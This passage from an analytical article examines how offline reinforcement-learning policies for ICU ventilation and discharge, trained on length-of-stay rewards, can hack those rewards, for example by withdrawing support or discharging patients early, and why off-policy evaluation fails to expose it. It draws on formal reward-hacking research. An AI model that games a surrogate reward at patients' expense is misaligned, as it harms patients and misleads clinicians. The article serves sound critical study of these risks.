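| Death just outside the window | Prolongs support of a dying patient | Moves the patient out before an ICU death, or closes a post-discharge window sooner |
| Better destination | Improves recovery | Sends the patient home instead of to rehabilitation |

The two kinds of policy are not entirely distinct. Roggeveen and colleagues included an action for no ventilation so that their models could learn from the whole admission, and they allowed the safer version of each policy to recommend stopping the ventilator only from certain settings. Under a reward that penalizes each day, stopping support for a patient with a poor outlook could raise the score.

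An algorithm could learn to stop treatment early from the short stays of patients who died after doctors and families decided to withdraw treatment. With a large penalty per ICU day and a small penalty for death, such a stay scores better than weeks of treatment that end in recovery. If the state doesn't include the decision to withdraw treatment, the algorithm can't distinguish withdrawal from an ordinary trial of breathing without a ventilator.

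Nanayakkara found a possible trace of such decisions in sepsis treatment. The share of patients on blood-pressure drugs fell as death approached, and earlier work had suggested that families may have asked to stop extraordinary measures. His survival-based policy also recommended these drugs less often near death, although it had no information about families' wishes, and he could not explain why. Whatever the cause, a policy can reproduce the pattern of withdrawal without the reasons for it.

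Doctors would reject many of the crudest recommendations, and most would never disconnect a patient who cannot breathe without the ventilator. Smaller changes that the reward induces are harder to recognise. A PEEP setting one band lower looks reasonable whether the policy recommends it because it protects the lungs or because patients on lower pressure left the ICU sooner.

### Wrong reward or misleading records

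Lower pressure might be associated with earlier discharge only because doctors use it for patients with milder disease. This *confounding* can mislead an algorithm even if the reward is perfect.

Suppose a database contains 100 mild and 100 severe cases and records every patient's true QALYs. Mild cases gain 6 QALYs whatever the pressure. Severe cases gain 2 on low pressure and 3 on high. Doctors sensibly give low pressure to 90 of the mild cases and 10 of the severe ones, and high pressure to the rest. The averages in the records are

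$$\text{low: } \frac{90 \times 6 + 10 \times 2}{100} = 5.6 \qquad \text{high: } \frac{10 \times 6 + 90 \times 3}{100} = 3.3$$

An algorithm whose state omits severity will recommend low pressure for everyone and predict 5.6 QALYs. The actual average would be 4.0, less than the 4.45 that the doctors achieved. Including severity in the state removes this error. The features in the Amsterdam models capture much of a patient's condition, but they may omit something a doctor notices at the bedside.

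Suppose that a randomised trial assigns patients to high or low pressure and researchers compare the two settings by length of stay. Severe cases stay an average of 16 days on high pressure and 10 days on low, because more of them die early on low. Randomisation removes the confounding, but the trial still wrongly favours low pressure, and enrolling more patients would make researchers more confident in that result.

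These errors would also look different once the policy was in use. Confounding would show up as a shortfall, with patients getting 4.0 QALYs instead of the expected 5.6. If the reward was wrong, stays could shorten exactly as predicted while patients lost years of life, and a hospital that monitored only length of stay would record a success.

In old records, confounding by severity and the mis-specified reward can both favour the same gentle treatment. Adding better measures of severity may shrink the estimated benefit, but it corrects only for the confounding. Researchers may then conclude that the remaining benefit is real, even though it is still measured in ICU days rather than quality-adjusted life years.

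### Hackable pairs of rewards

The examples so far depend on numbers chosen for them, and one may hope that a carefully designed surrogate would avoid the problem. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when that is possible. They call two rewards *hackable* if there are policies π and π′ such that

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

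where $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the expected returns on the two rewards. In other words, a change of policy can improve the surrogate and make the true outcome worse. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable.

In one of their examples, a robot cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values each clean room at 1. A reward of 1 each for the attic and the bedroom, and 0 for the kitchen, is unhackable. A reward for the attic alone is hackable because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen, which the owner prefers. Omissions are therefore harmless only if, taken together, they matter less than any single thing the reward includes. Length of stay fails this condition by a wide margin because it leaves out all the years after the ICU.

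Their main theorem is much stricter. If policies may choose at random between actions, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. An invented comparison of ventilator protocols shows why:

| Protocol | Mean ICU stay (days) | Mean QALYs |
|---|---|---|
| Low pressure | 12.0 | 4.0 |
| Medium pressure | 11.0 | 4.1 |
| High pressure | 10.0 | 4.3 |
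| Lottery at admission: 55% low, 45% high | 11.1 | 4.135 |

Among the three fixed protocols, shorter stays always go with more QALYs, so length of stay ranks them correctly. But the lottery has both a longer mean stay and more QALYs than medium pressure, so switching from the lottery to medium pressure improves the surrogate and harms patients. Some lottery will do this unless every day saved is worth exactly the same number of QALYs. Skalse and colleagues prove that the result also holds for policies that are nearly optimal, or that almost always pick the same action in each state, so limiting the search to sensible policies does not avoid the problem.

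By contrast, they show that a useful unhackable surrogate always exists for a finite list of policies, such as the three fixed protocols. The theorem does not establish that length of stay is such a surrogate, and researchers would need each protocol's QALYs to check.

In the table, the switch lowers QALYs by 0.035 per patient, which is far too little to detect in the available data. Under the definition, a loss this small makes the pair hackable, just as a doubling of deaths would. The definition is also symmetrical, so a policy with excellent QALYs and long stays makes the pair hackable too, although an algorithm that rewards short stays is unlikely to find it. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict and stress that a hackable reward need not lead to hacking. They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which optimising a deliberately imperfect reward led to hacking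 in 5 of 9 settings.

Some of the assumptions fit ICU records poorly. The theorems assume a finite number of states and a reward that depends only on the current state and action. Measurements such as blood pressure vary continuously, and a discharge bonus that depends on length of stay meets the second assumption only if the state includes the time since admission. The theorems also compare the true values of policies, but an offline algorithm can only estimate these values from a fixed dataset. With fewer than 800 outcomes, the estimation errors may well be larger than the disagreement between the rewards.

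### What happens to the things a reward leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a person who cares about several attributes of the world and wants more of each. Limited resources mean that they cannot all increase together. A machine keeps increasing a reward based on only some of these attributes. If this process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value, because until then the machine can lower it further and use the freed resources to raise a rewarded attribute.

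The paper illustrates its model with online recommendations, where a system balances four attributes whose squares can sum to at most 100. The same arithmetic works with early discharge, survival, physical recovery and mental recovery. If each starts at 5, the total value is 20. A reward for early discharge and survival alone is highest when those two are at 7.1 each and both kinds of recovery are at 0, which reduces the total to 14.1. A reward for early discharge alone is highest when early discharge is at 10 and the other three are at 0, for a total of 10.

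Under further conditions, the person's total value eventually falls below any given level, whatever attributes the reward includes. One condition is that extreme changes in any direction are either impossible or undesirable. Another is that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough to outweigh the gains.

The idea of a shared limit on resources fits discharge policies fairly well. ICU beds and nurses' hours are limited, and staff who are preparing an early transfer can't use that time to help a patient sit up and walk. The idea fits ventilator settings less well, because a pressure that protects the lungs may improve survival, later fitness and length of stay all at once, without taking resources from other care. The conflict arises only for some ventilator settings, such as one that improves oxygenation today but injures the lung.

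The worst result in the model, an arbitrarily large loss, cannot happen to a single patient either. Patient A had 6 QALYs to lose, or slightly more on a scale with negative weights. Offline training also stops once there is nothing more to learn from its table, whereas the machine in the model keeps changing the world. The model is more useful for predicting which way outcomes will move than how far. Something the reward omits is safe only as long as the policy cannot sacrifice it to improve something the reward includes.

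Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose either keeping the omitted attributes fixed or revising the reward at regular intervals. They prove that revision works if the reward always includes whatever currently matters most and the machine changes things slowly relative to how often the reward is revised. In intensive care, a revision that took quality of life into account would have to wait months for the questionnaires.

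A small reward for the wrong thing can also do great damage. In the central example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent can reach a goal with a very large reward, but must then wait a long time before it can try again. If the reward function also gives a little credit for an intermediate step, the agent earns more reward on average by staying at that step for good. Leaving the ICU is also an intermediate step, on the way to living at home. A patient can't remain at the moment of discharge, but she can be discharged more than once. If researchers join her admissions into one trajectory and give 100 points for each discharge, the policy earns 200 points for a patient who leaves on day 3, returns on day 4 and leaves again on day 8, but only 100 for one who leaves once, on day 6.

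### Correlations that hold only under existing care

Short stays are associated with better outcomes in most of the cohort studies, so length of stay does not seem to be an arbitrary surrogate. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a surrogate as a reward that has a positive correlation $r$ with the true reward in the situations that arise under a *base policy*, which in a hospital would be the doctors' existing care. The surrogate is hackable if the policy that maximises it achieves less of the true reward than the base policy does.

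The newer definition comes closer to what patients and doctors need to know. Under it, a ventilator policy that shortened stays and added 0.1 QALYs would not count as hacking, even if another policy could have added 0.3. Skalse and colleagues' definition would still class the two rewards as hackable, and *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) accordingly describes the newer definition as less strict.

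Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a lower limit on what the true reward can do. Let $\tilde z$ be the improvement in the surrogate over existing care and $z$ the improvement in the true outcome, both in standard deviations. Then

$$z \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\tilde z - \sqrt{(1 - r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

where $\chi^2$ measures how far the new policy changes the mix of situations and treatments. It is zero if nothing changes, and it grows quickly when the policy often leads to situations that were rare before.

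The limit guarantees very little if the correlation is weak. For a given $\chi^2$, the surrogate can improve by at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ standard deviations, and the formula rules out harm only if the policy achieves at least a fraction $\sqrt{1 - r^2}$ of that maximum. If length of stay and QALYs had a correlation of 0.9, the policy would need to achieve 44% of the maximum. With a correlation of 0.3, it would need 95%, which hardly any real policy could reach. A policy that falls short may still help patients, but the correlation alone does not guarantee it.

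A plausible surrogate fails badly in a medical simulation from the same work, where a policy gives insulin to patients with type 1 diabetes. The true reward reflects the patients' health, while the surrogate puts more weight on the cost of insulin. The two rewards are correlated under the base policy. A policy trained on the surrogate, with nothing to keep it near the base policy, scored −599 thousand on the true reward, compared with −72.6 thousand for the base policy and −43.4 thousand for a policy trained on the true reward.

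Laidlaw and colleagues then tried to keep the policy closer to the base policy. Penalising unusual actions brought the score back to about −74, no better than the base policy, while penalising unusual combinations of patient states and actions brought it to −47.6. A slightly smaller dose never departs strikingly from normal care, but many in a row take blood sugar far outside the healthy range.

This matters in intensive care because the usual safeguards there limit actions. If doctors followed every recommendation, even the policies in the Amsterdam ventilation study that move one band at a time could raise PEEP from the lowest of four bands to the highest in three hours.

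The definition compares rewards hour by hour, which can mislead when rewards come only at the end of a stay. With 300 hourly steps, both rewards are zero in 299 of them. Two final scores that are unrelated across patients would then appear correlated just because both are given in the last hour. If each score has a mean equal to its standard deviation, the hourly correlation is about 0.5. A fixed penalty for every ICU hour has the reverse problem, because it is the same in all recorded hours and cannot correlate with anything. Comparing whole stays avoids both problems, and the lower limit also holds for whole stays.

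Laidlaw and colleagues trained their policies in simulators, where researchers can observe what happens after a policy tries an action. They describe offline learning as a fundamentally different problem, in which the difficulty is missing data rather than a wrong reward, and they leave open whether offline methods would also prevent reward hacking. An ICU policy trained on length of stay faces both difficulties. Methods that keep the policy close to recorded care probably limit the damage, but researchers have to estimate $\chi^2$ from those records, which have the least data on the unusual situations that make $\chi^2$ large.

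## Whether tests on past records reveal a wrong reward

In off-policy evaluation, researchers normally calculate a policy's return from the same rewards they used for training. A policy that exploits a fault in the reward will therefore still score well in the test.

In an earlier example based on the Amsterdam reward table, the policy with 50% more deaths had an average terminal reward of 155, against 150 for the other. Researchers with unlimited records, no confounding and a flawless estimation method would correctly find that its average reward was 5 points higher. Anyone who relied on that estimate would wrongly choose the policy with more deaths.

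Testing on patients the algorithm has not seen can catch a policy that has learned chance patterns in the training data, but it does not reveal a wrong reward, because researchers score the new patients with the same reward table.

Roggeveen and colleagues also propose delta-Q, the Q-value of the policy's recommendation minus the Q-value of what the doctor did at the same moment. They suggest that a positive delta-Q may point to a better treatment, and that a sudden change could alert staff to reassess the patient. But a policy that always picks the action with the highest Q can never have a negative delta-Q, so every disagreement with the doctor looks like a possible improvement or, at worst, a tie. Only their restricted policies, which move one band at a time, can have a negative delta-Q.

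Delta-Q was largest when doctors used low PEEP and low oxygen, and the policies tended to recommend raising one or the other, but not both. Higher PEEP can improve oxygenation, which increases the hourly reward. But in the 2017 trial described earlier, patients who received reopening manoeuvres and a higher PEEP died more often. The Amsterdam policies may be harmless, since they don't recommend such manoeuvres and their patients had Covid-19. If they did cause similar harm, delta-Q could easily miss it, because it is built from the same reward.

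### Few recorded patients match the policy

Even the return on the stated reward is hard to estimate. *Weighted importance sampling*, a common method, gives each recorded stay $i$ a weight $\rho_i$ and averages the returns $G_i$:

$$\hat V = \frac{\sum_i \rho_i\, G_i}{\sum_i \rho_i} \qquad \rho_i = \prod_t \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

Here $\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the policy would choose the recorded treatment at hour $t$, and $\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that doctors choose it in that state. If doctors choose a treatment in 2% of similar cases and the policy always would, that decision multiplies the patient's weight by 50. Two such decisions multiply it by 2,500. The 2% is an estimate, and if the true figure is 1%, each such decision should multiply the weight by 100 instead of 50.

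A few patients can then determine the result. Simha and colleagues measure this with the *effective sample size*, the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. If 99 patients have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 50, the effective sample size is about 9, so the 100 records carry about as much information as nine equally weighted ones.

Long stays make the problem much worse. If a policy recommends a single action at each step, a stay counts only if the clinicians chose that action every time. With 99% agreement per hour, about 5% of 300-hour stays would match fully. That would be about 16 of the roughly 335 admissions that Roggeveen and colleagues kept for testing. With 90% agreement, the chance of a full match is about 2 in 100 trillion. Real agreement may be far lower. The ventilation policies that Xu and colleagues trained matched the clinicians' treatment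 in about a fifth of time steps.

This also matters for a reward based on length of stay, because short stays have fewer steps and match more easily. At 99% agreement per hour, the chance of matching throughout is 62% for a two-day stay and 5.5% for a 12-day stay. The weights correct for this on average, since a matching 12-day stay counts about 11 times as much as a matching two-day stay. But if the test data contain 20 patients of each kind, the chance that no 12-day stay matches is about one in three. The estimate is then based only on patients who left or died within two days. If most of them left alive, a reward for short stays will make the policy look excellent.

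Roggeveen and colleagues use an estimator called MAGIC, which combines such weights with predictions from a model of how patients respond to treatment. The result then depends less on a few matching records, but errors in the model affect it. They warn that the quality of the evaluation "degrades severely" when the recommended action is rare in the records.

A policy that exploits a reward by departing far from existing care is therefore the hardest to test. Keeping a policy close to existing care makes it easier to test but leaves less room for improvement.

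### Changing the weights in the Amsterdam study

Roggeveen and colleagues knew that a single reward function was a weak basis for choosing a policy. They trained 69,120 models under the six weightings of the intermediate reward and derived two policies from each, one unrestricted and one that could move only one band at a time. Of these 138,240 policies, 17,182 performed well in an ordinary off-policy evaluation.

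They then scored these policies under the five weightings they had not used to train them, a procedure they call *cross off-policy evaluation*. Only 9,635 policies (56%) still did well. The other 7,547 had looked good only because of one particular balance between hourly and final points, and a researcher using a single weighting would have had no reason to reject them.

This is a useful filter, but a policy can pass it even if its terminal reward gets worse. Suppose that passing means scoring higher than the doctors at every weight. If a policy changes the average intermediate total by $\Delta I$ and the average terminal reward by $\Delta T$, its advantage at weight $w$ is

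$$w\,\Delta I + \Delta T$$

Suppose a policy gives patients an average of one extra day of good oxygenation, worth 72 points at a weight of 1, but 5 more patients in every 100 die in the ICU on day 20 instead of surviving with 200 points. Each of these deaths lowers the terminal reward by 300 points, so the average terminal reward falls by 15. At the lowest weight, 0.25, the extra oxygenation adds 18 points, which outweighs that loss, and at higher weights it adds more. Without discounting, the policy therefore scores higher than the doctors at all six weights despite the additional deaths.

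The six weights did not include 0, at which only the terminal reward counts. Adding a test at that weight would expose this policy.

Testing more weights would still not show whether length of stay is a good surrogate, because all six versions gave the same terminal points for leaving within three days, going home and dying. Patients A and B therefore have the same terminal reward at every weight, though their lives afterwards are very different. To test the surrogate, researchers would have to train policies on one terminal outcome and evaluate them on another, for instance by dropping the points for early discharge and scoring only hospital survival or return home. The Dutch database contains both outcomes, so this partial check was possible, but a check against QALYs was not.

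Roggeveen and colleagues suggest that doctors and patients could together choose a reward that fits the patient's preferences, such as survival or quality of life. Their six weightings don't let them choose between these two, because survival, length of stay and discharge destination are all in the terminal reward. A patient who would accept a higher risk of death for a better life afterwards has no weight to adjust.

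Chance is also a problem. With so many policies tested on so few patients, the highest of the 138,240 uncertain estimates will tend to belong to policies favored by chance in the test data. Repeating the evaluation with new weights doesn't remove this effect, because the patients are the same. If one heavily weighted patient happened to recover quickly, her terminal points raise the policy's score in all six versions.

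The researchers also inspected what the best policies recommended. One model ranked in the top tenth and passed every evaluation, but it was biased against one combination of settings, a PEEP of 10 to 14 with 80% to 100% oxygen. They thought this could rule it out for clinical use and concluded that off-policy evaluation alone is insufficient. Inspection works well for faults of this kind because a doctor can see that a common treatment is missing. A doctor is less likely to notice a problem with a policy whose settings all look reasonable but whose patients leave a day earlier and recover less well.

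### Changing the goal

*Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?* (Lu, Shahn and colleagues, 2020) compared policies trained for different goals, using the records of 7,956 sepsis patients and the same type of neural network as the later Amsterdam study. The models chose among 25 combinations of intravenous fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure.

The short-term reward was the hourly change in a patient's predicted risk of dying within 30 days. The long-term rewards combined survival time, up to a year after admission, with an organ-failure score at the end of the stay. The long-term rewards are closer to what patients care about, but the policies trained on them recommended high fluid doses more often. With one version of the long-term reward, the policy recommended the maximum dose 40% of the time.

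Lu and colleagues also trained each model five times from different random starting points, and the recommended doses varied more between runs under the long-term rewards. The estimated values of these policies were similar, so those estimates gave little reason to choose one policy over another, even though the policies would have treated patients very differently.

Nobody knows which of the policies would have been best for patients, and instability is expected when each patient provides a single, late outcome, so this result is not evidence for short-term rewards. It does mean that replacing length of stay with a better outcome could make learning harder, and that the usual tests might not reveal whether the new policy was an improvement. Lu and colleagues could not feasibly apply the off-policy estimator they used for the short-term reward to the long-term ones, so they selected among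 the five runs by the models' own Q-values.

Modelling choices unrelated to the goal also affected the recommendations. When the researchers left past treatment out of the patient's state, the recommended doses of fluid rose to between 1.7 and 3.1 times the original level. They suggest that the model could no longer learn the harm done by accumulated treatment. Because a modelling choice can change doses this much, a difference between two policies cannot be assumed to come from their rewards.

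Romero-Hernández and Camara checked a policy against an outcome missing from its reward, which the Amsterdam cross-evaluation did not do. Closer agreement with their pain-only policy was associated with more deaths, and closer agreement with their pain-and-survival policy was associated with fewer.

The researchers left off-policy evaluation to future work. Differences in patients' illnesses could explain both correlations. For patients with many other illnesses, the pain-and-survival policy departed from the doctors' usual doses, while the pain-only policy reinforced them.

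Suppose the choice of drugs has no effect on survival. Of 1,000 patients with few other illnesses, 5% die, and the doctors' agreement with the pain-and-survival policy averages 0.95 on a scale where 1 means identical doses. Of 1,000 patients with many other illnesses, 25% die, and agreement averages 0.90. Patients with higher agreement will then die less often, although no change of dose could have saved anyone.

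Training alone can produce this pattern. An algorithm that penalises deaths learns to favour the doses that survivors received, including doses they received because they were less ill. Held-back records from the same hospital contain the same link between illness and dosing, so the policy will agree more closely with the care of survivors there too. This confirms that the pattern is not an accident of the training sample, but doesn't establish its cause.

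The experiment is still a better test of a reward than an evaluation that scores the policy by that same reward. It was possible only because the database included deaths after discharge. A similar check for length of stay would examine whether patients whose treatment agreed more closely with the policy had better later survival and quality of life. With careful adjustment for how ill the patients were, this check could give a useful warning, but it could not prove safety.

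### Policies that decide on discharge

A reward for short stays can harm patients most directly through discharge decisions. Two studies evaluated discharge policies on records from the same Boston hospital, and both reported deaths or failed discharges separately from length of stay.

Lejarza and colleagues sorted patients into 400 health states, and their policy chose every 12 hours whether to keep or discharge each patient. The reward function subtracted 1 point for every half-day in the ICU and a larger or smaller penalty, which the researchers varied, for a failed discharge. A discharge failed if the patient died or returned to the ICU within 30 days, so the penalty was the same for a patient who came back for one night and recovered as for one who died.

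| Penalty setting for a failed discharge | Average stay, compared with doctors | Share of failed discharges, compared with doctors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 days shorter | 2.00% lower |
| 3 | 2.4 days longer | 2.83% lower |

At the lower setting, length of stay and the rate of failed discharges both appeared to improve. The higher setting added about 3.3 days to the average stay and lowered failed discharges by only a further 0.83%. If that 0.83% means percentage points, the higher setting added nearly 400 ICU days for each failed discharge avoided.

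The failure rates cover only the patients whom the policy discharged, so they can fall even if the policy helps no one. Suppose 15 of 100 discharges fail under the doctors' care. If a policy keeps the 10 patients at highest risk, including 5 of those 15, and discharges the other 90, the failure rate falls from 15% to 11% even if staying longer does nothing for the 10. The researchers also compared their policy with one that discharged the same number of patients at random, and theirs did better. This shows that the policy can identify patients at high risk, but not that keeping them in the ICU helps them.

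A more serious problem is that the test included only stays that ended with doctors discharging the patient. It left out everyone who died in hospital, for whom an early discharge could be most dangerous. When Lejarza and colleagues applied the policy to these patients separately, they found that it could discharge people during a brief improvement, before they rapidly deteriorated and died. This danger does not appear in the main comparison of stays and failures. The researchers recommend combining the policy with a doctor's assessment and a short period of observation.

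They also calculated confidence limits for the total cost under each policy. At a penalty of 3, the upper limit for their policy was below the lower limit for the doctors. If their model of patients is right, this is strong evidence that their policy does better than the doctors on the chosen mixture of ICU days and failed discharges, but it doesn't show that a patient would choose that mixture.

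Simha and colleagues used a different method, the *g-formula*. They fitted statistical models to the records to predict how a patient's measurements change over 12 hours and her risks of dying in the ICU and after discharge. They then simulated patients forward in 12-hour steps under a given discharge rule and counted the deaths by day 90. As a check, they simulated the doctors' own decisions and estimated 19.1% mortality, reasonably close to the 20.08% in the records.

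| Discharge rule | Estimated 90-day mortality | Median ICU stay (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors' own decisions | 19.1% | 2 |
| Everyone leaves on day 3 | 17.4% | 3 |
| Discharge unless there are danger signs | 18.0% | 0.5 |
| Discharge only if 15 measures of stability are all met | 86.0% | 35 |

The danger-sign rule seems to save both lives and ICU days. It keeps patients in only for severe problems such as very low blood pressure, deep unconsciousness or dependence on controlled ventilation. An initial check was reassuring, but mostly because it counted patients whom both the rule and the doctors would keep in. With these patients included, the rule's decisions matched the doctors' in more than 10,000 records at a time and in at least 60% of cases. Only a separate count of the patients whom the rule would discharge revealed the shortage mentioned earlier, with 3,476 matches in the first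 12 hours and hardly any after that.

The confidence interval doesn't reflect this shortage. It puts the change in mortality between −4.4 and −0.6 percentage points, which would normally count as a statistically significant benefit. But the interval assumes the model is right and measures only how much the result would vary with a different sample of patients. The model could be wrong about patients whom doctors hardly ever discharge.

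The result for the day-3 rule is an even clearer warning. The rule sends everyone to the ward after three days, including patients who still need a ventilator, yet it has the lowest estimated mortality in the table. Its interval is consistent with no effect, and Simha and colleagues present it as a simple benchmark, not as a safe way to run an ICU. But a believable model should still predict that this rule causes deaths. They acknowledge that the estimated risk after discharge varies too little between rules, which would explain why their model doesn't predict this.

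The cautious rule fails in the opposite direction. It requires 15 conditions, including a normal temperature and normal kidney values, and no recorded discharge met all of them. In the simulation, patients who could have gone to the ward stay for weeks, and 85.5% of all patients die in the ICU. The doctors' records contain few patients who are well and still in the ICU after a month, so the model has little data on such patients. A small error in the estimated risk of death then accumulates over a long stay. For example, a 2% risk per half-day amounts to 76% over 35 days.

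Nobody would believe the 86%, so that error is easy to spot. A similar error in the 18.0% would be much harder to notice, because the figure is plausible and a hospital short of beds would welcome it. The simulation also did not let patients return to the ICU, whereas many of the real patients returned, and some may have survived because they did.

Many patients may well stay longer than they need to, and these results don't refute the case for discharging them earlier. Reporting deaths and length of stay separately is better than combining them in a single score, but it only helps if both can be estimated from the records.

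### When the records change the order of events

Most studies divide the records into equal time steps before training. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) examines 50 studies of offline reinforcement learning in healthcare, 43 of which did this. Sepsis studies often use four-hour steps.

Dividing records into time steps can reverse cause and effect. Suppose a patient's blood sugar jumps at 10:10 and a nurse raises the insulin at 10:20, both within a four-hour step from 8:00 to 12:00. A common method pairs the treatment in each step with the measurements from the step before. The nurse then appears to have raised the insulin while the blood sugar was normal, and the jump appears to follow the treatment. In ICU records, Frost and colleagues found this reversal in more than 70% of cases where a measurement and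 the insulin change that followed it were in the same step. The rate was already that high with one-hour steps, the length used in the Amsterdam ventilation study.

The same problem could affect data on ventilator settings. If a patient's oxygen drops and staff raise the PEEP ten minutes later, hourly data may show the PEEP increase before the drop. An algorithm could then learn that raising PEEP lowers oxygen. Frost and colleagues did not study ventilation, so how often this happens is unknown.

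To see how much such errors matter, they used a simulator of type 1 diabetes with 30 virtual patients and decisions at irregular intervals. A simulator lets researchers compare a policy's predicted return with its actual return. They trained three algorithms on the original data and on versions with regular time steps. All policies trained on four-hour steps did worse than the simulated clinician that produced the data, and some did up to 60% worse than policies trained on the original timings.

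Off-policy evaluation on the same regular steps did not reveal this. It predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times as high as those the policies achieved. With the original timings, the predictions for the two algorithms that try to improve on existing care were reasonably accurate.

The reward in this experiment was sensible, based on the risks of high and low blood sugar, so a poor surrogate did not cause the failure. An ICU policy trained on length of stay could have both a poor surrogate and an inflated estimate of its return. The size of the error may be different in intensive care, because the simulated patients were simpler than real ones and the timing of decisions was random, whereas ICU staff act sooner when a patient gets worse.

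Lu and colleagues had already tried to avoid part of this problem in 2020. When a treatment occurred mid-hour, they moved the later measurements into the next step, which they noted was rare in the field. Frost and colleagues recommend keeping the natural intervals and using algorithms that can handle them.

### From records to trials

Studies of treatment policies nearly always report that the policy beats the doctors. In a 2024 review, *Does Reinforcement Learning Improve Outcomes for Critically Ill Patients?*, Otten, Jagesar and colleagues screened 1,033 articles and included 18 journal articles and 18 conference papers. Every article reported better results than clinicians, but all the comparisons used past data, and none showed that patients had actually done better. The reviewers rated the risk of bias as high in all the articles, mainly because of how the researchers had evaluated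 their policies.

If every published policy passes a test, a pass provides little information about any one of them. Selection probably explains some of the uniformity, since researchers can train many models and report the best, and journals may be less interested in a policy that scores worse than doctors. The weaknesses described above may explain the rest. The review covers work up to March 2022, so later studies could have done better.

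Later studies have projected large benefits. A 2025 study of when to start vasopressin, a drug that raises blood pressure in septic shock, used the records of more than 14,000 patients. According to the commentary *ABC'S of AI*, the study projected that the odds of death would have been 19% lower if doctors had followed the model (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). Death is a far better outcome to report than length of stay, but confounding could still bias the estimate. By a standard calculation, an unmeasured factor could account for the whole benefit if it was associated with both the timing of the drug and death by risk ratios of about 1.46 each. Something a doctor notices at the bedside but does not record could plausibly have associations that strong.

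Some researchers now state these limits. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* describes its policy as a source of hypotheses, not a causal treatment rule, and calls for prospective trials. It also acknowledges that its reward left out some things that mattered.

Such trials are uncommon. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 healthcare studies published between 2016 and 2026. Three had tested their models prospectively in people, two had used a simulator, and the other 45 had relied on past records alone.

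A trial removes the problems of matching and confounding, but it can reveal a wrong reward only if it measures something better than the reward. In 2023, researchers in China published a trial of RL-DITR, a system that recommends insulin doses, in 16 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. Mean daily blood sugar fell from 11.1 to 8.6 millimoles per litre. The trial had no control group, and blood sugar is itself a surrogate, although it has far more evidence behind it than ICU length of stay.

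A trial of a ventilator policy could likewise use blood oxygen or length of stay as its main outcome, which would make it quicker and cheaper than following patients for months. But if the ARDS Network had judged its trial of breath sizes by blood oxygen on day 3, it would have recommended the large breaths.

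## Rewards closer to the outcome that matters

The most direct remedy for missing post-discharge data is to obtain the data and score patients on their later outcomes.

### Adding the years after discharge

If researchers can match hourly ICU records to a register of deaths, they can score survival time instead of length of stay. The match in MIMIC-IV covers only one year, and a state register can miss people who die in another state. In Sweden, researchers can trace almost every patient's survival for years, because hospitals and the population register use the same identity number for each resident and nearly all ICUs report to a national registry. They would still have to collect the hourly ventilator settings from each hospital.

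Over one year, patients A and B would both score 1, but over five years A would score 5 and B would score 2. Survival time doesn't measure the quality of those years, so researchers also need questionnaires.

Far fewer patients have questionnaire data. At the 30% completion rate of the Dutch follow-up study, about 335 of the 1,118 admissions in the Amsterdam ventilation study would have complete answers. The guidelines for the Swedish registry's follow-up programme have focused on patients who spent at least four days in the ICU, so a policy that shortened stays from five days to three would move patients out of the group whose quality of life the registry measures.

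Researchers can partly correct for missing answers by counting some patients more than once. In the earlier example of 100 survivors, 80 had a utility weight of 0.8 and 20 impaired patients had a weight of 0.2. If all 80 answer but only 5 of the 20 do, the plain average of the answers is 0.76. If the records show who was impaired at discharge, each of those five can count four times, and the average falls to the correct 0.68. If none of the 20 answers, this method can't correct the error.

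Linked data would not remove confounding either, and each patient would still provide only one late score.

### Predicting QALYs at discharge

Instead of waiting eight years for patient A's QALY total, researchers could predict it from her condition when she leaves the ICU. In 2019 the economists Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang set out when such a prediction can replace the real outcome. Their *surrogate index* combines two datasets. One follows people for years and contains their background $X$, several short-term measurements $S$ and the long-term outcome $Y$. Researchers use it to fit the prediction

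$$h(s,x) = \mathbb{E}[\,Y \mid S=s,\ X=x\,]$$

The other dataset contains the treatment $W$ and the same short-term measurements, but no long follow-up. If chance decided who got the treatment, its estimated long-term effect is the difference between the average predictions:

$$\hat\tau = \mathbb{E}[\,h(S,X) \mid W=1\,] - \mathbb{E}[\,h(S,X) \mid W=0\,]$$

In a ventilator trial, $W$ could be high or low PEEP, $S$ could be oxygen needs, kidney function and muscle strength on leaving the ICU, and $Y$ could be QALYs over five years.

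The estimate is correct under three conditions. $X$ must include everything that influences both the treatment and the outcome, unless the treatment was randomly assigned. The treatment must not help predict $Y$ once $S$ and $X are known, which extends Prentice's condition from one measurement to a set. $S$ must also predict $Y$ in the same way in both datasets, which could fail if researchers applied a model from before the pandemic to Covid-19 patients.

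Several measurements together can meet Prentice's condition even when length of stay alone does not. In the earlier example of patients discharged on day 8 instead of day 10, the prediction based on length of stay was 5 QALYs, but the true figure was 4. A prediction that also used the patients' oxygen needs at discharge could have been much more accurate.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme in California. Using employment figures from the first year and a half, they estimated the programme's effect on employment over nine years, with a standard error 35% smaller than the real nine-year data gave. The gain in precision could be larger for QALYs. In the earlier calculation, a trial needed about 14,000 patients per group to detect an improvement of 0.1 QALYs. It would need about 2,800 per group if the prediction explains 20% of the variation in QALYs between patients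 and the treatment affects QALYs only through the measurements used in the prediction.

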